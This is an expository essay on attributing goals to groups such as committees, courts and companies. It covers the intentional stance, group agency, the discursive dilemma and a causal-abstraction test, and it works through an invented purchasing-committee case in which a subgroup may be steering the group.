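# Attributing goals to groups and detecting when a subgroup steers them

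## Groups, goals and steering: the terms and a worked case

People often ascribe goals to groups. Newspapers report what a government intends, economists model a firm as one actor with preferences, and courts ask what a company knew. When a group has done something harmful or odd, the practical question is whose goal the act served. Suppose a city council rezones a field for housing. The council may be doing what voters elected it to do, it may be following habits that nobody chose, or two councillors who own the field may have steered the decision. The minutes would show the same vote in all three cases, so telling them apart takes some vocabulary and a good deal of other evidence.

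### The basic terms

A *goal* is shorthand for what an entity is trying to bring about. In *Aligned with Whom?*, a chapter on whose goals AI systems serve, Korinek and Balwit (2022) give the example of a driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crosswalk. The driver infers that the person wants to cross, which is a much faster way to predict the next few seconds than working out where each leg movement will take them. Social scientists often write a goal as a ranking of outcomes. An observer can predict choices from the ranking or infer the ranking from choices, though several rankings may fit the same few choices. Korinek and Balwit apply all this unchanged to organisations, such as a university that pursues research and education. They count an entity as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals, so the same robot can be an agent while it works and a piece of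 metal when someone recycles it.

A *group agent* is a group whose behaviour makes good sense once an observer ascribes goals and beliefs to the group itself. The philosopher List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, gives the United States Supreme Court as a likely example, along with companies, universities and states. A *mere aggregate* is a collection of individuals whose combined behaviour can't be explained by a goal of the whole, such as the people who happen to be on Times Square at a given moment. The two differ mostly in organisation. Unlike a mere aggregate, a group agent has an *aggregation procedure*, a rule or routine that turns the members' views and acts into the group's decision. A jury, for example, deliberates and votes.

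A group's *mandated goal* is the goal that its charter, task or accepted procedure sets for it. A jury's mandated goal, for example, is to reach a verdict on the evidence. A group's *revealed goal* is the goal that best predicts what it does, whatever its spokesmen say. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson consistently denied knowing that smoking was dangerous. *Shaping the Institutional Mind* (Tollefsen, 2025) recounts how company documents that reached a researcher in 1994 showed that it had known for decades. The goal of protecting its business, rather than its customers' health, predicts that conduct.

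A group's revealed goal can differ from its mandated goal without anyone acting in bad faith. Setting a mandate is a form of delegation, and Korinek and Balwit identify where delegation goes wrong. The principal (the party who hands over the task) may misjudge what she wants or convey it badly, and the delegate may fail to turn the goal into the right actions. The principal also has to leave the delegate some discretion, since a delegate without any is of little use, and that discretion allows a delegate with a different goal to do damage.

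A *subgroup* is any set of members smaller than the whole group, even a single member, such as the treasurer of a sailing club. A *coalition* is a subgroup whose members coordinate with one another, such as three directors who agree on their votes before each board meeting. *Steering* happens when a subgroup makes the group act for the subgroup's goal instead of the mandated one, covertly or by going around the accepted procedure. A chairman who removes the strongest applications from the file so that the hiring panel picks his nephew is steering the panel. He would not be steering it if he argued openly for his nephew and won the vote. *Collusion* is steering by a coalition that coordinates in secret. *Capture* is steering so complete and lasting that the group's revealed goal is the subgroup's goal.

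### The intentional stance

Identifying a revealed goal requires a method for inferring goals from behaviour. The best-known method is the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then does the same for its desires. Finally, she predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. As a rule of thumb, she assumes the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. She needs a special explanation to attribute false beliefs or self-destructive desires to it.

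Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the object's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as its maker intended. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance is worth adopting when the other two are impractical. Most chess players could not trace the workings of a chess computer, but they can predict that it will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

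Ascribing a goal to a committee is useful only if it helps an observer predict decisions that she could not have predicted as easily without it. This standard extends Dennett's reply to the objection that the method is too permissive. The method seems to allow us to say that a lectern stays where it is because it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that this ascription adds no predictive power, because the observer already knew the lectern would do nothing and tailored the beliefs to fit.

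Adopting the stance is a choice, but whether it predicts well is a matter of fact. Dennett imagines Martians who predict human affairs by computing the behaviour of individual particles. They foresee every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors, but they miss something real if they don't notice that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. He concedes that such patterns are imperfect and that two rival interpretations of the same behaviour may be about equally good.

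Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the stance to any system whose behaviour it predicts and explains, "whatever its innards", and other philosophers have applied it to groups. *Interpreting Organizations* argues that organisations have a rational point of view, which makes them interpretable and hence genuine agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses a simpler test, treating the group as a black box whose status as a collective agent depends only on whether calling it one helps to predict its behaviour. List adds that observers presume a human being is an agent and give up the presumption only in the face of persistent, global irrationality, whereas the burden of proof for a group falls on whoever claims it is an agent. That burden isn't met for a stampede, because the interactions of frightened individuals explain it better than any aim of the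 crowd.

Some people regard all talk of groups having beliefs and goals as useful fiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of the Federal Reserve "believing" that interest rates ought to remain low, which is strictly false on this view. Philosophers in the field have mostly resisted the view, partly because holding organisations responsible seems to presuppose that they literally have such states. Tollefsen objects instead that calling the ascriptions metaphors doesn't explain why they are useful. For someone investigating a vote or a purchase, the dispute may matter less than it seems, since a fiction that predicted the group's behaviour well would be enough.

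A more awkward objection is that someone who predicts that an airline will drop an unprofitable route may be predicting what its managers will do. Once she knows what they want, attributing a goal to the airline may add nothing to her prediction. Whether it adds anything varies from group to group. The goal belongs to the way the airline works if other managers in the same posts would have made the same decision, but a prediction that fails when one manager leaves was probably about that manager.

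The stance ascribes beliefs as well as goals, and a group's beliefs can be harder to ascribe. Tollefsen discusses *United States v. Bank of New England*, in which three tellers cashed checks for one customer, each for less than $10,000 but totaling more. The law required banks to report cash transfers above that sum. The supervisor knew the rule but not the transactions, and no employee knew both. The employees went free, but the court found the bank guilty because it held that a corporation has the collective knowledge of its staff. The 9/11 Commission reached nearly the opposite conclusion about knowledge scattered inside the FBI, saying that the bureau "lacked the ability to know what it knew". The two ascriptions serve different purposes. A court that assigns liability can add up what the employees knew, but an observer who wants to predict a bank's next move has to find out which information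 reached the people who act on it.

Tollefsen also argues from the bank's case that ascription can change the group. She writes that banks changed their behaviour because of the ruling, and that most now use software to track deposits and identify reportable ones. On her view, treating institutions as agents makes them more agent-like. An investigator should therefore be wary of mixing evidence from before and after an accusation, since a committee that learns it has been accused of favouritism may well start to behave differently.

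### What members want, what they jointly intend, what the group wants

The sentence "the committee wants X" can express three separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

"The group wants X" may mean that every member wants X. List calls this summary of individual attitudes an aggregate attitude. In practice people often settle for "most members", and then the answer depends on the rule used to combine attitudes, such as majority, average or median. Pollsters make such claims about teenagers or the electorate. The people in the sample need not know of one another, and the claim doesn't imply anything about what they will do together.

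Saying that the members jointly intend X is a stronger claim. On List's analysis, the shared attitudes that make coordination possible require that every member holds the attitude, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this, and so on. A well-known puzzle shows why the beliefs about other members' beliefs matter. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. However many times he gets through, the general who sent the last message cannot be sure that it arrived. So neither general dares to attack, though each would willingly attack alongside the other.

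Philosophers disagree about what else joint intention requires. Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* sets out the main accounts. Michael Bratman requires individual plans to mesh, though they need not match. Margaret Gilbert thinks that a joint commitment binds people into a "plural subject", which acts as one. List doubts that every joint action needs a new subject of this kind. When two friends carry a piano downstairs together, their intentions to get it down and their mutual awareness seem enough to explain how they manage it.

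The third claim, that the group wants X, concerns the attitudes that guide the group's own actions. It can be true even if most members have never thought about X. List points out that a state acts through its intelligence services on matters most of its citizens have never considered. He finds the three kinds of attitude almost logically independent.

Coordinated behaviour does not show which claim is true. The lecture slides *Collective Goals* point out that "The goal of their actions is to find a new home" can mean either that each action is separately aimed at finding a home or that the actions have this aim only when taken together. The second reading fits swarming bees, whose actions are together directed at finding a nest, and we can say this without attributing intentions or commitments to them. The slides suggest that coordination is enough for a collective goal if coordination of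 that type normally makes the outcome more likely. By that standard, strangers on a crowded street have the collective goal of not colliding. Similarly, a series of votes that all help one bidder could occur without the voters having planned it.

List also describes groups that keep doing what their members privately dislike. Students on some campuses believe that others are more comfortable with heavy drinking than they are, and the drinking continues partly because nobody knows how many would rather stop. So an outcome that hardly any member wants doesn't prove that a subgroup is secretly steering the group.

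### An invented case: the purchasing committee

The following case is fictional, with numbers small enough to work through by hand. A purchasing committee has nine seats and decides by majority, so five votes are enough when every seat is full. Its mandated goal is to accept the cheapest adequate bid. It awards 60 contracts, each time choosing between a supplier called V and one rival.

V was cheaper for 20 contracts and won all of them. It was more expensive for another 40 and won 16. The same three members attended the meetings for 20 of those 40 contracts, and V won 15. Substitutes took their seats for the other 20, and V won one.

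| Contracts | Number | V won | Rival won |
|---|---|---|---|
| V cheaper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| V dearer, the three members present | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| V dearer, substitutes in their seats | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| All contracts | 60 | 36 | 24 |

The record lists prices, winners and, for the 40 contracts on which V was more expensive, who sat in the three seats. It doesn't include an independent assessment of whether each bid was adequate.

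Before examining the three members in the table, a careful investigator asks whether the committee behaves as an agent at all, because a mere aggregate has no goal of its own to compare with a mandate. If it does, she works out which goal best predicts its awards and compares that goal with the mandated one. If the two differ, she then asks whether a subgroup is steering the committee. A badly worded mandate could also produce the gap, as could three members who know more about the products than their substitutes do. Last, she considers which level her answer applies to, because an answer that holds for the committee may not hold for the company that contains it or for the three members, who may be a group agent in their own right or simply three people with similar tastes.

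## Which groups can have goals of their own

To find out whose goal the purchasing committee served, an investigator first has to establish that the committee can have a goal. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for this. Most start from a definition of agency that covers machines or animals as well as people, then work out how a group could meet it.

### What an agent needs

List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011), as summarised in Lewis-Martin's *What kinds of groups are group agents?* (2022), defines an agent as a system that has representations of its environment, has motivations, and can process the two and act on its environment to further the motivations. This definition is functional, which means that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of what it does, whatever it consists of. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, defines desiring an outcome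 as being disposed to intend any act that one believes will bring it about, and believing something as being disposed to intend the acts that would further one's desires if it were true. Because each definition relies on the other, nobody can infer a group's goal from its conduct without assuming something about its beliefs. For example, a committee that buys the more expensive product may want to help the supplier, or it may believe that the cheaper product is defective.

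*Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) describes a minimal agent, a robot whose only goal is to stand objects upright on a table. It scans the tabletop and, when it finds a bottle on its side, adjusts its movements to the bottle's size, shape and position. It may fail, for instance by knocking a glass off the edge, but under normal conditions it achieves the same result in different ways. Pettit calls this purposive flexibility. He thinks a sunflower lacks it because the plant follows the sun but copes with hardly any other change. Lewis-Martin uses a weaker criterion and counts plants as agents because they actively pursue their own survival.

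People who act together don't automatically have this flexibility as a group. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can or will attempt the rescue alone, so they form a human chain and save the child together. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. An observer could only guess which plan such helpful people would have chosen. A company or a church, by contrast, has procedures that determine how it will pursue its purposes when circumstances change, and these procedures keep working when new people take over the posts.

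Peter French made a similar argument about companies in 1979. He held that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts and their powers, and rules for recognising which decisions are the corporation's. When directors vote in line with that structure, their votes are also an act of the corporation, done for the corporation's reasons. Suppose two directors vote for a merger to please a friend and a third votes for it to earn a bonus. The company may still be merging to enter a new market. Pettit regards French's decision structure as broadly the same as the organisational structure that he and List require. French's argument explains why the merger is the company's act, but it doesn't establish that the official reason explains the merger, since the directors could have found that reason afterwards as a pretext.

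### How members come to act for a group

Ant and bee colonies pursue goals, but on Pettit's account the individual insects have no discretion over what they do. People do, so a human group can act only if its members knowingly go along with their own parts and let others play theirs. Pettit calls this acquiescence and sets a low standard for it. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation acquiesces, as long as he foresees that following his instructions will contribute to what the company does. Loyal service is therefore weak evidence of what a member wants.

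Members also need a set of goals and beliefs to go along with. Pettit takes his model from Thomas Hobbes, who imagined a group that appoints one spokesperson and lets that person decide what the group seeks and believes. The spokesperson may direct every step or may set routines and intervene only when they break down. Either way, the spokesperson's words create the group's attitudes rather than describe existing ones, because the members have agreed to act on those words.

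On this view, a company's beliefs are the ones its members follow when they act for it, even if its press office announces something else. If managers at Brown & Williamson planned their business around what the company's own documents showed about smoking, its public denials did not express what the company believed.

The last of Pettit's five elements is the capacity to make commitments. Someone who merely reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say either that she misread her own mind or that she changed it. Avowing an intention gives up the first excuse, and pledging it gives up both. A group's authorised voice creates the group's attitudes, so the group can't claim that the voice misread them, and everything it declares in that voice is at least an avowal. A group can also pledge an intention when a reputation for keeping its word is valuable enough to hold it to its plan.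 It can't pledge a belief, because new evidence may force it to reconsider. Pettit says that purposive flexibility, acquiescence and an authorised voice that the group constructs for itself would strictly be enough for group agency, and that the capacity for commitment inevitably comes with them.

### The discursive dilemma

Pettit argues, against Hobbes, that a majority vote can't take the place of a single spokesperson, because a majority can contradict itself even when no voter does. He calls this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) presents it as a generalised form of a paradox that the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager had found in courts with several judges.

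In a hypothetical case, three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. They all accept that he owes damages if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and that otherwise he owes nothing.

| | Valid contract? | Work left undone? | Damages owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

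Each judge is consistent. Judge A thinks that the builder had a valid contract and kept it. Judge B thinks that he had a valid contract and broke it. Judge C thinks that he left the work undone but had no valid contract. Yet different majorities hold that there was a valid contract (*p*), that the builder didn't do what it required (*q*), and that he owes nothing (not-*r*). He owes something (*r*) exactly when *p* and *q* are both true, so the three majority views cannot all be true.

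The trouble arises because a different majority accepts each premise. Judges A and B accept the first, judges B and C accept the second, and only judge B accepts both. The effect can be much larger in a bigger group. In a committee of nine, four members might accept only *p*, another four only *q*, and one both. Each premise then passes by five votes to four, although eight members reject the conclusion.

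How often this contradiction occurs depends on how opinions vary. If each of three judges were equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of answers, independently of the others, 6 of the 64 possible line-ups, or about 9 per cent, would produce it. Real judges hear the same evidence and talk to one another, so the figure is only an illustration.

A court can avoid the contradiction by using a premise-based procedure. It votes on whether there was a contract and whether the builder broke it, and derives the answer about damages from those votes. The builder then pays, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on damages, and the builder doesn't pay. This matches most judges' view of the outcome, but no majority supports a reason that would justify it, since most judges believe there was a contract and most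 believe he broke it.

The two procedures can also give different results when either of two grounds is enough for the conclusion. Suppose an appellant deserves a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A vote on the outcome grants the retrial by two to one, but neither ground has a majority, so a premise-based court refuses it.

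Pettit prefers a mixture that he calls a straw-vote procedure. Members vote on each issue as it comes up and check the result against earlier votes. If it fits, they adopt it provisionally. If it doesn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that clash and discuss which of them to give up. The three judges could decide that there was no contract, that the builder did the work, or that he owes damages after all. Each of these would make the court consistent but go against what a majority of the judges believed when they voted. If nobody will revise a vote, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

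Other ways of combining members' opinions issue by issue run into similar trouble. In an early theorem, List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected issues like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight and treats all issues alike. The theorem doesn't rule out letting one member decide every issue, because the members then don't have equal weight. A court that decided only what all its judges agreed on would be consistent, but in the builder's case it would decide nothing.

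### Why the group's view is not the members' view

A group can reverse its view on a question even when none of its members change their views on that question. Suppose that judge C in this case becomes convinced that the builder did the work. He still opposes damages because he thinks there was no contract, and his colleagues don't change their minds about anything, so the vote on damages is still two to one against. Yet a premise-based court, which would have ordered the builder to pay before C changed his mind, now finds by two to one that the builder did the work and orders no damages.

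So an observer who knows only what each member thinks about damages can't work out the court's view. This is the sense in which Pettit says a group can have a mind of its own. The court's view still depends on its members, since under the premise-based procedure the judges' answers on the contract and the work together determine its finding. Under the straw-vote procedure, the finding also depends on which vote the judges agree to give up.

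An open and accepted procedure can thus produce an outcome that most members privately reject, even when nobody steers it. But someone who controls the order of votes can also steer the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a presiding judge rules that earlier votes stand and that later answers must be consistent with them. If the court votes first on the contract and the work, the builder pays. If it votes first on the contract and damages, it has to conclude that he did the work. If it votes first on the work and damages, it has to conclude that there was no contract.

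### Real agents, fronts and fictions

Some groups only look like agents. Pettit says that a group with a single spokesperson, as Hobbes describes, might not be a group agent. It could be one individual, the dictator, who has got other people to pursue his desires according to his beliefs. A family firm in which the founder decides everything may be like this.

Pettit's 2014 chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* covers the evidence that would distinguish an agent from a front for individuals. We can recognise an agent by how it copes with its impersonal environment or by how it deals with other agents. Pettit thinks both kinds of evidence may be relevant for a human being, but that in practice only dealings with others, direct or indirect, can establish that a group is an agent. The groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments, and he concludes that they are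 agents in their own right.

Making commitments does not by itself show that a group has goals of its own, because a shell company can sign contracts too, and its sole owner may keep them only while it suits him. If a group keeps a commitment after the people in charge have come to dislike it, or after they have left, that counts against its being a front. The test also works poorly for groups that avoid dealing with outsiders. A secret price-fixing ring, for example, might pursue a goal with great flexibility and never promise anyone anything.

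Kirk Ludwig holds that, strictly speaking, only individuals are agents and only individuals act. He accepts that people do things together and that it can be sensible to talk of a group's acts, but he treats such talk as a manner of speaking. On this view, to say that the court ordered the builder to pay is to say that three judges each cast votes under a rule they had accepted, and that those votes led to the order. The discursive dilemma doesn't refute this view, since the three judges and their rule are enough to explain the result.

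Pettit's best reply is that a rational group can't simply adopt its members' opinions. On at least one issue it has to take a position that a majority rejects, so someone who assumes it always agrees with the majority will get some of its decisions wrong. He allows that the members remain ultimately in charge, which brings his view closer to Ludwig's than their language suggests. Ludwig can accept that predicting the court requires knowing its rule and its earlier findings, and Pettit can accept that the court is only people following procedures. They still disagree about whether to call the court an agent, but an investigator could use the same evidence either way.

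Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group agent could begin. On Pettit's theory, a collection of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason together as a group. But a collection that can undertake something seems to be an agent already. One possible answer is that the founders, like the rescuers on the beach, can jointly agree on a constitution without yet forming an agent. The group agent appears once they start to follow it.

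### Acting together without a group agent

That answer depends on people sometimes acting jointly without forming a group agent, and philosophers disagree about what such action involves. Bratman, who explains it through meshing plans, thinks that people who jointly intend something must each intend it. Gilbert, who bases it on joint commitment, disagrees. She imagines two people who start a task together and then both privately lose the will to finish. In her view, they still jointly intend to finish it until they say otherwise, though neither intends to individually.

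Roelofs finds Gilbert's example somewhat persuasive but sides with Bratman, because only the binding commitment that each person made to the other seems to remain. Gilbert also holds that people can jointly believe something none of them believes, if they feel bound to speak and act as though it were true. Some critics reply that this is acceptance rather than belief. The distinction may matter in practice to someone trying to predict what a committee will do. If members feel bound by a policy they no longer support, the policy probably predicts what they do in open session better than what they do unobserved.

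Whichever account is right, joint intention is not the same as group agency. The rescuers on the beach have a joint intention but are not a group agent. Shussett notes that List and Pettit also allow for a group agent without a joint intention in certain circumstances. Stoutland (2008) complains that the literature on shared action has an individualist bias because much of it concentrates on cases such as painting a house together or moving a piano. A person could conceivably do these things alone. It's harder to see how someone could pass a statute alone, and such examples tend to favour the view that some acts belong to groups.

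Roelofs proposes a middle category between a mere aggregate and a group agent. If people in a park run for the gazebo because they expect rain and want to stay dry, they are an aggregate, and we can explain what they do by what each of them separately believes and wants. A court is a group agent if it imposes a harsh sentence because of a set of beliefs and aims that most of its members don't hold in full. People in the middle category have *joint* beliefs and desires, which means that they each hold the belief or desire and are in a position to form a joint intention based on it.

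Roelofs works out what the second condition requires from cases where it fails. Five friends would each like to go to a bar together, but none knows that the others would, so they all stay at home. Two people want to meet but can't communicate, so they never settle on a place. In other cases everyone wants the result but nobody is willing to contribute. People are likely to act on their common desires if they can tell each other what they want, agree on a plan and resist the temptation to leave the work to others. Roelofs calls the groups that do this most often quasi-agential, because they resemble agents in some respects without meeting the full standard. A neighbourhood that regularly organises itself against flooding but has no officers or rules might be one.

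This category is useful for studying coalitions. Three committee members who all prefer one supplier are an aggregate. If they know of one another's preference and can coordinate on it, they can pursue it together, even without a constitution, a spokesperson or a procedure for settling contradictions. An investigator who looked only for full group agents would miss them.

### Groups that keep themselves going

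Lewis-Martin thinks that all these accounts leave out a prior question, which is what makes a group one thing with a boundary. His answer comes from the enactive school in cognitive science, which studies how living systems maintain themselves. A system is autonomous if its processes sustain one another and would run down without that support. In a bakery, sales pay the wages, the wages keep the bakers at work, and their bread brings in the sales, so these processes form one system. The customers are necessary too, but they aren't part of the bakery, just as the sun isn't part of a plant.

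Lewis-Martin uses this test against two rival accounts. Carol Rovane holds that a group agent exists where people share a commitment to being rational together, which includes resolving conflicts among beliefs, accepting what those beliefs imply and ranking preferences coherently. Lewis-Martin objects that such a commitment doesn't distinguish a party's working members from a voter who merely urges friends to support it. Raimo Tuomela bases group agency on collective acceptance, so John and Jane would form a group agent if they take themselves to be jointly painting their house. Lewis-Martin replies that the staff of a large organisation may know only their own tasks, and that software and machines now do much of its work without accepting anything. He classes reading groups, friends and romantic couples as mere collectives.

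His examples of independence from members are less convincing than his account of boundaries. He points out that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died, which fits his view but is a single case. He also argues that a majority of a company's members could never strike if their attitudes matched the company's. But a strike shows a conflict between the staff and whoever sets the company's course, and that could be the managers or the owners rather than the company itself.

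### A checklist and five cases

These accounts suggest five questions that an investigator could put about any group:

1. Does it pursue the same ends by different means when circumstances change?
2. Does it have a procedure for settling its aims and beliefs, which members follow when they act for it?
3. Does it notice and repair contradictions between its decisions?
4. Would it go on in much the same way if other people filled the posts?
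5. Can it make commitments to outsiders and keep them?

The first question matters most because a group that doesn't pursue anything flexibly has no goal to identify. The second and third help distinguish a group's goal from a set of similar individual goals. The fourth helps to expose a front, and the answer to the fifth provides the evidence Pettit prefers.

| | Flexible pursuit | Procedure members follow | Repairs contradictions | Outlasts its members | Makes commitments |
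|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd fleeing rain | No | No | No | No | No |
| Market | Only in appearance | None that sets a common aim | No | Yes | No |
| Jury | Within one trial | Yes | Through discussion | Barely | Hardly |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| State | Yes | Yes, often several | Imperfectly | Yes | Yes |

The crowd is the easy case, and none of these philosophers needs a group agent to explain it. The answer would change a little if the people in the park saw one another struggling and together dragged a tarpaulin over the gazebo's leaking roof. Pettit would call that joint action. Roelofs could ascribe to them a joint desire to stay dry, if they could form joint intentions to satisfy it.

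A market is easier to mistake for an agent because it adjusts. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises, people drink less coffee, and farmers elsewhere plant more. Each trader is pursuing his own ends, and nobody is directed to aim for a balance between supply and demand, even though the market can be described as seeking one. List and Pettit regard talk of what the market demands as shorthand for a pattern in individual beliefs and behaviour, and Lewis-Martin agrees. The company that runs a stock exchange may well be an agent, but the people who trade on the exchange don't form a group agent as a result.

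The accounts disagree about whether a jury is an agent. It has a clear task, works from whatever evidence the trial produces, and has an established way of reaching a verdict, all of which count toward agency on Pettit's functional criteria. However, its range is narrow and it disbands after one case. It also can't sign a contract or promise how it will decide, so it shows little of the evidence of agency described in his 2014 chapter. It probably fails Lewis-Martin's test, because the court summons and dismisses the jurors, and the jury doesn't produce the conditions of its own survival. If the jury announces only a verdict, outsiders also can't check whether its reasons are consistent.

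A company satisfies most of the conditions, which is why writers on the subject often discuss companies. Tuomela and Lewis-Martin would disagree about what the company includes, since only Lewis-Martin readily counts the ordering software as part of the agent. Ludwig would accept that a company behaves in an organised way but deny that it acts. A company whose owner overrides every procedure may fail the fourth question, regardless of its articles of association.

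Pettit counts states as group agents, and they make treaties and honour earlier governments' debts. Millions of citizens have never agreed on a common aim, so an account based on collective acceptance must either stretch the idea of acceptance or limit the agent to officials. Pettit's account requires only that citizens acquiesce, even unwillingly. Consistency is harder to secure, because a legislature, a court and a ministry may each speak for the state and contradict one another for years. It may then be more accurate to ascribe the goal to the ministry than to the state.

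The purchasing committee does well on the second question, since it has a mandate and a voting rule, but less well on the fourth. When V was more expensive, the committee nearly always chose the cheaper rival if substitutes filled the three seats, but usually did not if the regular members attended. If the committee's procedures fixed its goal, its choices should not depend so much on whether three members attend. The committee may have no stable goal of its own, or it may have one that those three members can override. Choosing between these descriptions requires finding out which better predicts the committee's decisions.

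## Testing whether a group behaves as one agent

A model of the purchasing committee as a single buyer and a model of it as nine voters may predict the same awards for years. Their predictions are more likely to diverge when something changes, such as the prices, the members or the cost of a bad purchase. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond build a formal test on this idea. A group counts as one agent if a model with a single decision-maker makes the same predictions as a model of all the members, both in normal conditions and after someone intervenes. The simpler model is then a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one.

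A group and its members can call for quite different descriptions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of termites. It may be unreasonable to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, but that goal could predict the colony's behavior very well.

### Agents as systems that adapt

The test needs a definition of an agent that can apply to a person, a machine or a group. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

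The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite side. If it chooses right, it finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if it chooses left, 30 per cent. If an experimenter makes the cheese more likely to be on the left and gives the mouse time to learn, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It will also do so if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that merely has a habit of turning right will keep choosing right in both cases.

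Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently. A committee bound by a rulebook may also be like this, with part of the agency lying with whoever writes the rules.

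A committee that always accepts the lowest bid is applying one fixed policy, even though it looks responsive because its awards follow the prices. It would give better evidence of agency if it changed its policy, for example by no longer accepting the lowest bid after cheap suppliers began to deliver faulty goods.

### The test step by step

The investigator first models the members as a *causal game*, using the framework from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Each item also has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of a chance event is a set of probabilities, and the mechanism of a decision is a member's policy. A policy can depend on other mechanisms. For example, a member may vote differently after learning that a supplier has become unreliable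 or that colleagues have started to vote differently.

The model also needs an assumption about how members choose their policies. The usual one is that each member plays a *best response*, a policy with the highest expected payoff given everything else, including what the other members do. If every member does this, their policies form a Nash equilibrium, and a game may have several. The framework also allows looser assumptions, such as members settling for nearly the best policy.

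A decision-maker is then an agent with a particular goal if its policy is a best response, judged by that goal, in every situation. This definition is very permissive. If an observer claims that a committee is indifferent between all outcomes, every policy is a best response, and the committee is an agent whatever it does. The claim never leads to a false prediction because it leads to no predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial agent* as an agent whose policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes rocks and fixed habits. It doesn't exclude empty goals such as total indifference, which also fits a committee that changes its policy for no reason, so an investigator has to reject those goals separately.

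The second step is to propose a one-agent model. For the purchasing committee, this could be a single buyer who chooses between V and a rival and wants the cheapest adequate product.

The third step connects the models with two translations. One, written τ, turns members' acts into the group's act. Here, five or more votes for V become "the buyer chooses V". The other, written ω, turns changes in the members' circumstances into changes in the one-agent model. A new price list for the members becomes a new price list for the buyer. But a secret bonus for one member might become a change in the buyer's goal, or it might have no translation.

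In the fourth step, the investigator compares the predictions. Let M be the members' model and G the one-agent model. X stands for what happens in the first and Z for what happens in the second. For every intervention *y* that ω can translate, the models have to satisfy

Pr( τ(X) | M, do(*y*) ) = Pr( Z | G, do(ω(*y*)) )

The left side comes from intervening on the members and then translating what they do, and the right side comes from translating the intervention and then letting the single agent respond. The two sides must also agree when nobody intervenes. If there are several equilibria, each side is a set of probability distributions, and the two sets must match. Finally, the investigator checks that the decision-maker in G is a non-trivial agent with the proposed goal.

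The committee's record shows how a group might fail the test. When V was more expensive, it won 75 per cent of the contracts with the three regular members present and 5 per cent with substitutes. Suppose the contracts were otherwise alike, so that the swap caused the difference. The model of a buyer who wants the lowest price contains nothing that corresponds to the swap. If ω translates the swap as no change, the predictions disagree. The investigator could save the one-agent model by translating the swap as a change in the buyer's goal, but the goal would then depend on whether those three members were present.

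A valid one-agent model can also support conclusions about the members. In *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove for a related framework that a causal dependency in the simplified model implies one in the detailed model. For example, if the price affects the single buyer's choice, it must also affect something among the members.

### The actor and the critic

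A group can pass the test even if none of its members has the group's goal. One example is an *actor-critic* system, a common design for software that learns from a numerical reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor picks the action. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor's payoff is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's payoff falls with the square of its prediction error. Neither part is trying to maximise the reward. The critic does just as well by correctly predicting a small reward as a large one, and the actor does well whenever the critic's prediction is high, even if that prediction is wrong.

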